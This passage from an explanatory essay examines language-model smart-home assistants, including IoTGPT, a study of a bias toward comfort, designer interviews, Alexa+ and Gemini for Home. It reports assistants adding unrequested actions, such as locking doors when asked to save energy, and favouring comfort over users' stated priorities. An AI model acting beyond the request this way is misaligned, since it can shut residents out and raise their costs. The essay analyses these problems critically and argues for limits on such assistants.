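*Refine* fills in the blanks from a table of the person's preferences for air quality, brightness, humidity, noise, temperature and security. The model compiles this table from past use of the devices, and can make separate tables for sleeping and exercising. If the person likes a cool room at night, the model might enter 20 °C, or choose a fan speed in a home with no air conditioner. If it has no evidence of a preference, it uses a cautious default and flags the choice. It can also add tasks at this stage, such as locking the windows for someone whose habits suggest a concern for security.

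The software then tries the commands in a simulated copy of the home and sends any error messages back to the model for correction. Finally, the person can review the plan on a phone and change it in ordinary language. IoTGPT saves the corrections for similar requests.

IoTGPT's table, like a thermostat that learns from dial turns, can't distinguish settings people choose to save money from settings they like. If someone keeps a room cold to save money, IoTGPT could apply that "low" temperature to every heater and fan in the home.

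### An extra locked door

Yu and colleagues tested IoTGPT on 97 requests in a simulated home with 26 devices, with user review switched off. With the best-performing language model, it produced all the required commands for 83.5% of requests on the first attempt. Sasha, an earlier system, did so for 49.5% with one of the same models. When the researchers reworded the requests and let IoTGPT use its memory of the first round, its success rate rose by up to 18%.

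IoTGPT also issued commands the test did not call for in 8% to 22% of first-round requests. When told to save energy if nobody was home, it switched off appliances and also locked the door. Yu and colleagues consider many of these additions potentially useful. Two of the more capable models scored lower on the test, which the researchers attribute to the extra tasks those models proposed.

Locking the door saves no energy, though, and could shut out a child who comes home without a key. A bedtime plan that locked the front door would also keep out the neighbour who helps the woman dress, for whom she leaves it open. At the rates in the test, someone who made ten requests a day and never reviewed the plans would get one or two unrequested actions daily.

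Fifteen people aged 24 to 32 also tried the system. They gave IoTGPT an average of 6.0 out of 7 for matching device settings to preferences, compared with 3.0 and 2.2 for two earlier systems. But the preferences weren't their own. The researchers had a language model invent 100 records of device use, IoTGPT built a preference table from those records, and participants judged the results against that table. The study shows that IoTGPT follows a preference table well, but it can't show whether a table built from someone's behaviour describes what they need.

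Yu and colleagues warn that preferences can conflict. Someone may want a bedroom both cool and quiet, but an air conditioner makes noise. IoTGPT's reference table of command effects lists the change in temperature but not the noise, so the prototype switches the air conditioner on. A light sleeper might well prefer a warmer, quieter room. Because of the omission, the prototype favours coolness every time, though nobody decided that it mattered more than quiet.

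### Simulated users and a gap of up to 81 points

A second study, *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026), looked at a conflict between comfort and how long the air conditioner runs. Language models simulated all its users, who were 50 invented Californians in four versions each. Two versions put comfort first and two wanted the air conditioner to run for less time. Within each pair, one volunteered its preferences and the other waited for the assistant to ask.

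The assistant ran on DeepSeek models and controlled devices such as thermostats, fans and blinds. In one task it prepared the home for someone's return, and the arrival time then changed. In the other it had to keep a bedroom comfortable until a set time while the room gained more heat than expected. A program checked whether the result satisfied the user's stated priority. The table shows how many percentage points more often the assistant satisfied comfort-first users:

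| Model playing the users | Preparing the home | Keeping the bedroom comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 37.0 | 81.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37.8 | 53.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 45.0 | 72.0 |

A gap of 81 percentage points means the assistant satisfied the shorter-runtime users in at most 19% of those trials, since no group can be satisfied more than 100% of the time.

Part of the gap may come from the test itself, because each priority had its own check and keeping the runtime short may be harder, especially when the task is to keep a warming bedroom comfortable. The result went in the same direction under all three simulation models, which is some reassurance, but those models may share tendencies, and the assistant came from one company throughout. Zhu and colleagues treat the result as a reason to run tests with real users and say it is not evidence of energy savings or user satisfaction.

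### A trade-off that nobody wrote down

If assistants in real homes are also biased towards comfort, the bias will be harder to find than Mozer's price of one cent per complaint, which anyone who read his formula could see and object to. A language model contains no such formula, and its bias might come from its training text, the company's instructions to it, or the word "comfortable" in the request.

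It would still affect what people pay. An air conditioner that draws 1.5 kilowatts and runs for one unnecessary hour a day costs about £16 a month at 35p per kilowatt-hour, and the household in the earlier pricing example had £12 to last until Friday.

Any plan for a hot bedroom trades some electricity for some comfort, so the assistant applies a rate of exchange whether or not anyone has thought about it. One could call an unintended lean a fault rather than a value judgment, since nobody chose it. But a fault is a departure from what the designer intended, and here the designer may not have intended any particular balance. The company can measure the rate with tests like this one, then ask households what they want or publish a default. If it measures the lean and releases the assistant unchanged, it has made the value judgment itself.

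### What the designers say they do

*From Rights to Rites* (Vishwarupe, Fléchais and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 33 people who worked on Amazon's Alexa, Google's Nest and Microsoft's Azure IoT, a platform for connected devices. Most were designers, developers or user researchers. The interviews took place between February and April 2025, mainly in India and Britain. In the title, "rights" means legal duties and company policies, and "rites" means a household's own norms of care, privacy, hierarchy and respect.

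The interviews revealed four recurring tensions:

| Tension | The worry | What practitioners do |
|---|---|---|
| Automation and autonomy | Convenience can weaken a household's sense of control | Limit what they delegate to the system, make actions reversible and ask for explicit permission |
| Helpfulness and intrusiveness | The same action can seem caring or interfering | Adjust tone and timing, and give people a way to refuse |
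| Personalisation and predictability | Learning can feel like surveillance | Ask for consent in stages and limit learning in sensitive areas |
| Transparency and obscurity | Full explanations overwhelm people, and silence can seem deceptive | Show a small, constant signal and explain more on request |

For the bedroom request, an action would be reversible if the person could undo it by saying "put it back". With staged consent, an assistant might adjust the lights for a few weeks before asking whether it may also learn the person's sleeping hours. One interviewee said a team shouldn't raise a system's autonomy "without letting people say no".

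Another said that the team sometimes learned more from users' extended silence than from feedback forms, which the researchers classed as reading a sign of discomfort. Mozer's controller and the Nest both treated a lack of complaints as satisfaction. Wrongly suspecting a problem is safer than wrongly assuming satisfaction, but a designer who hears nothing still has to guess why.

The practitioners were describing their own work, and the researchers found them through professional contacts. Their accounts show that people inside the companies had thought about consent and restraint, but not how often the products followed the strategies or whether households noticed.

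### When a question is worth the interruption

When a request leaves out details, IoTGPT guesses them and has the user review everything once at the end. Yu and colleagues chose this over asking more questions, which might reduce the guessing, because they thought repeated requests for details would burden the user. Participants reported less effort with IoTGPT than with the SmartThings app, where they had to choose every setting by hand. But the researchers didn't test a version that asked more questions, so the result doesn't show how many would be too many. They acknowledge that checking the plan for unsafe commands also burdens the user.

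Zhu and colleagues provide some evidence of what happens when an assistant doesn't ask. In a related test with a car assistant, simulated users cancelled a stop on their route. The assistant respected their travel preferences 18 to 44 percentage points more often if users volunteered those preferences than if they waited to be asked. A second task, adding a breakfast stop, gave mixed results. These users were simulated too, but many real people, like the patient in the January house, don't volunteer what they want.

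How useful a question is depends on how much trouble a wrong guess would cause. Suppose a question takes four seconds to answer. If the assistant picks the wrong lamp one time in five, and correcting it takes five seconds, guessing loses the person an average of one second, so asking every time would waste their time. If it instead locks the door while someone is outside one time in fifty, and that person waits half an hour, guessing loses an average of 36 seconds, even before counting the cold or the fright, so the assistant should ask.

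Asking about a lasting trade-off can also prevent many later questions. A user can answer "Should I keep the room cool even if the air conditioner runs longer?" in a few seconds, and the assistant can reuse the answer until circumstances change, for example when someone falls ill or loses a job. The question also has to reach the right person. IoTGPT shows its review on a phone, which is little help to someone in bed if only their spouse has the app.

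Asking is more caring when the answer could change something that matters to the person. Otherwise it mostly passes the designer's work on to them, and a tired person may start saying yes to everything. The Californian households had already lost patience with frequent thermostat notifications.

### Alexa+ and Gemini for Home in late 2026

Amazon and Google both sell home assistants that use language models to interpret vague requests. Hively (2026) reports in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* that all Amazon Prime members could use Alexa+ free of charge by October 2026. According to Amazon's *Controlling Your Smart Home with Alexa+*, a customer can say "It's dark in this room" and the assistant will treat the remark as a request and adjust the lights.

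Alexa+ also does some things without being asked. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, says the assistant can learn a home's patterns, start a morning routine when it recognises a particular person, and warn that a garage door is unlocked. Amazon describes it as "proactive when it's important", giving examples such as suggesting an early start in heavy traffic and mentioning that a gift the customer wanted is on sale. The sale alert serves the shop's interests as well as the customer's, and the customer may not separate the two.

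Amazon's earlier approach to unprompted actions was more cautious. iDrop News' *Amazon Alexa Now Harnesses AI to Control Your Home without Your Voice* explains that the Hunches feature originally offered to do things such as lock the door, then waited for a yes. Amazon later let customers set up automatic actions for the devices they chose, which is close to the staged consent that practitioners described. Amazon was less careful in its move to Alexa+. In January 2026, it began switching some Prime members without asking first, and customers complained about consent and the opt-out controls, according to Ticong (2026), in *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning*.

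Google's assistant, Gemini for Home, was still in early access in November 2026. It accepts requests such as making the living room "a little warmer", according to the changelog that Droid Life (2026) reprinted. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* says that switching a home to Gemini affects everyone there and cannot be undone. That is hard to reconcile with making actions reversible, and other members of the household may have had no say. Households can keep the older Google Assistant only until 2 August 2027, when Gemini will replace it on all home devices, as Schenck (2026) reports in *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*.

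Google offers some permission controls. With the top subscription, people can ask what the cameras saw that day, and a household manager can restrict this to people whose voices the system recognises. The manager makes that decision for everyone on camera. In April 2026, Google's release notes announced fewer unnecessary questions (Google, 2026). In November, Google let Gemini ask which device someone meant when several matched a request, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers*. The two changes are compatible, because asking which of two heaters to switch on is more useful than asking whether the person has finished speaking.

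The same sources document many failures. Google fixed confusion between morning and evening alarms in May, and its late October update dealt with silent alarms. In November it fixed rare cases in which Gemini did not set a sleep timer. Keverenge (2026) reports two further repairs in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and fixes*. Gemini had sometimes lost track of which lights a person had just mentioned, and told people that nothing was playing when they asked it to stop the music.

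Most of these faults are only annoying, but someone who relies on an eight o'clock alarm to take medicine could miss a dose if the alarm rang in the evening or made no sound. The notes don't record how often the faults occurred. Keverenge reports that some users were warming to Gemini as it got faster. After living with Alexa+ for some time, a Consumer Reports tester found it a big step forward for controlling a smart home, despite an occasional strange glitch.

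### General software with narrow permissions

Neither commercial assistant is a narrow system. Alexa+ can book a holiday, as Wilmot (2026) reports in *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday*. IoTGPT does less, but it still controls much more than a thermostat does, including lights, locks, cameras and air conditioning.

A general assistant can still have narrow permissions. Ordinary software can sit between the language model and the devices and check every command against a short list of permitted actions. For "make the bedroom comfortable", the list might allow changes to the lights, blinds and fan, and any temperature from 17 to 23 °C. The software would block door lock commands, purchases and messages to relatives, even if they seemed sensible as part of the model's plan. Google made a small change of this kind in March 2026 by limiting "turn off the kitchen" to the lights,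 so a slow cooker on a smart plug should stay on.

Such limits reduce the harm from mistakes that nobody predicted. One participant in Yu and colleagues' study complained that SAGE, an earlier assistant, had suddenly raised the television volume to 100. The researchers suggest capping the volume at, say, 50. The cap would work whether the error came from mishearing the request, misreading the manual or inventing the number. It would also make the value judgment visible again, since somebody has to choose the limit and can explain why.

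A limit can also block a good response to an unusual need. If the bill-payer capped the bedroom at 20 °C, the assistant could correctly account for the patient's fever and still be unable to set the room to 21 °C. As with the minimum temperature for price-responsive heating, the limit should restrict the software's guesses, not the resident's explicit instructions. The assistant should accept "make it 25" from the person in the bed, but it shouldn't choose 25 °C because someone said "comfortable".

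Companies are mostly expanding what assistants can do. Amazon (2026) gave device makers new ways to make all their features available through Alexa+, so customers don't have to search through complex settings. This helps people who find menus difficult, but it also gives the model many more settings to get wrong. Google's early-access tools let outside AI agents create and update household automations, according to Keverenge's report on the early November update.

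An automation needs stricter permission than a single action because it repeats. If an assistant misunderstands "keep the bedroom cool" and opens the window, the person who asked can close it. If it creates a rule that opens the window every night, the rule may still be running in winter. The assistant could read a new rule aloud and wait for a yes, then let the rule lapse after a month unless someone who sleeps in the room renews it.
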